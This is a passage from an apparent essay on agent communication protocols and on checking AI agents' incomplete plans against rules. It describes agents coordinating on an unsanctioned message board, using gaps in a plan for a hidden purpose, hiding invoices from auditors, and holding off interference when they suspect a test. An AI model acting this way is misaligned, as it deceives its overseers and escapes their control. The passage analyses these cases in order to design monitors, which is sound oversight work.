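*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the failure to rigidity, because the languages depended on formal vocabularies that people had to write by hand for each subject. A FIPA message could name the vocabulary it used, but FIPA provided no way to reconcile two different ones (*A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, 2025). The standard message types also rarely fitted an application exactly, so, according to Chopra and Singh's *Agent Communication* (2012), developers added undocumented layers of meaning. This history shows that a formal definition achieves little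 if nobody can detect violations. It doesn't show that checkable meanings doomed the languages, because the problems were mostly practical.

Current agents mostly use much looser protocols. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent delegate work to another. Both specify the format of a message but leave the language models that read it to interpret most of its meaning. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) contrasts this with FIPA's formal definitions and warns that nobody can verify what a tool's description means.

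Yuan and colleagues found similar gaps across 18 protocols. Most had become better at delivering and structuring messages but offered little support for clarifying or verifying what the messages mean. For example, a request to book a flight to Springfield can be well formed, but the protocol has no built-in way for the receiving agent to ask which Springfield the sender means.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* also deliberately allows agents to work together without sharing their "internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains that the delegating agent instead sees a description of the other agent's abilities, the task's status (such as "working", "completed" or "failed") and the results. This is closer to Singh's approach than to FIPA's because the status concerns the progress of the work and not the agent's beliefs, although "completed"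 is still only the agent's own report.

A general requirement to disclose plans would conflict with the design of A2A, which more than 150 organisations support. The conflict would be smaller if an agent had to show its plan only to a checker, which could approve the plan without revealing it to the other company. A2A messages can carry structured data, including a formal plan, but the receiver would still need evidence that the sender is following that plan.

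A requirement would also cover only the channels it governs, and agents could communicate through others. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the AI evaluator METR, describes OpenAI agents coordinating on an unsanctioned message board.

### Plans with gaps

An agent often has to commit to a plan before it can know every step. *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (Bratman, 1987) treats intentions as parts of incomplete plans. For example, someone who decides in March to attend a conference in May can book the flight and hotel later.

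The decision still affects what they do in the meantime. They have to work out how to get there, and the decision rules out a conflicting trip that week. *Précis of Michael E. Bratman, Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* calls this second effect a "filter of admissibility" on later choices, and says that plans are incomplete because people have limited resources. Computers have limits too, and *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) applied this approach to the design of artificial agents.

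A checker can treat an incomplete plan as the set of all the complete plans it allows. If every one of them obeys the rules, the agent can safely fill in the details later. Suppose a company limits the cost of a trip to $1,000, and an agent submits one of these plans:

| Stated plan | Highest possible cost | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Book a flight and a hotel | no limit | fails |
| Flight up to $700, hotel up to $500 | $1,200 | fails |
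| Flight up to $600, hotel up to $400 | $1,000 | passes |

The last plan passes without naming an airline or a hotel. A stated plan therefore needs only enough detail to ensure that every permitted way of completing it obeys the rules. The middle plan fails because the two bookings together might exceed the company's limit, even though each is within it. People face a similar constraint. According to the summary of Bratman's account in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, someone who fills in a plan with smaller plans must be able to carry them all out together.

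When the agent later chooses a flight, a monitor only has to confirm that the flight costs no more than $600. If no such flight exists, the agent must submit a revised plan, and the checker has to count what the agent has already spent toward the limit. Otherwise the agent could spend $400 on a hotel, submit a new plan that covers only an $800 flight, and exceed the limit even though both plans passed.

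The gaps that make such a plan practical also leave room for a hidden purpose. If two flights each cost $550, the agent could choose the one whose airline pays the agent's developer a commission. That choice would comply with the approved plan, and the plan would not reveal the reason for it. A tighter statement, such as "the cheapest flight that arrives before noon", would leave less room, but the person writing the rules would have to know in advance what matters to the traveller.

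### Rules that don't depend on motives

Bratman also distinguishes between the effects someone intends and those they merely expect. In the invoice example, an agent that wants to save money might expect the auditors to lose access, while an agent with something to hide would intend it. A complete formal description of the plan's effects would include the loss of access in both cases, so a reader couldn't tell from it which effect was the goal.

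Cohen and Levesque's idea of a persistent goal suggests a way to tell the two agents apart. The company could give the auditors another way to search the invoices and see whether the agent interferes. An agent that only wanted to save money would have no reason to interfere, but one that wanted to hide the invoices would keep trying to hide them. This is useful evidence, but not proof, because an agent that suspects a test can wait to interfere. Its written reasoning might also reveal the motive, though models increasingly reason without writing anything down.

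A requirement to submit checkable plans could therefore enforce the claim about steps, provided that the approved plan is what runs or a monitor blocks any forbidden departure from it. It couldn't enforce the claim about purpose, though it could make agents state their reasons, which investigators could later compare with a long record of behaviour. Approval shouldn't depend on those reasons being true.

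People can sometimes turn a restriction on purpose into rules about actions. A hospital might allow an agent to open medical records only for treatment. A checker can't confirm that purpose, but it can require that the patient has an appointment that day and that nothing from the record goes to anyone outside the treating team. An agent that also wanted the information for something else could still open the record on the day of an appointment, but the rules would limit where it could send what it found.
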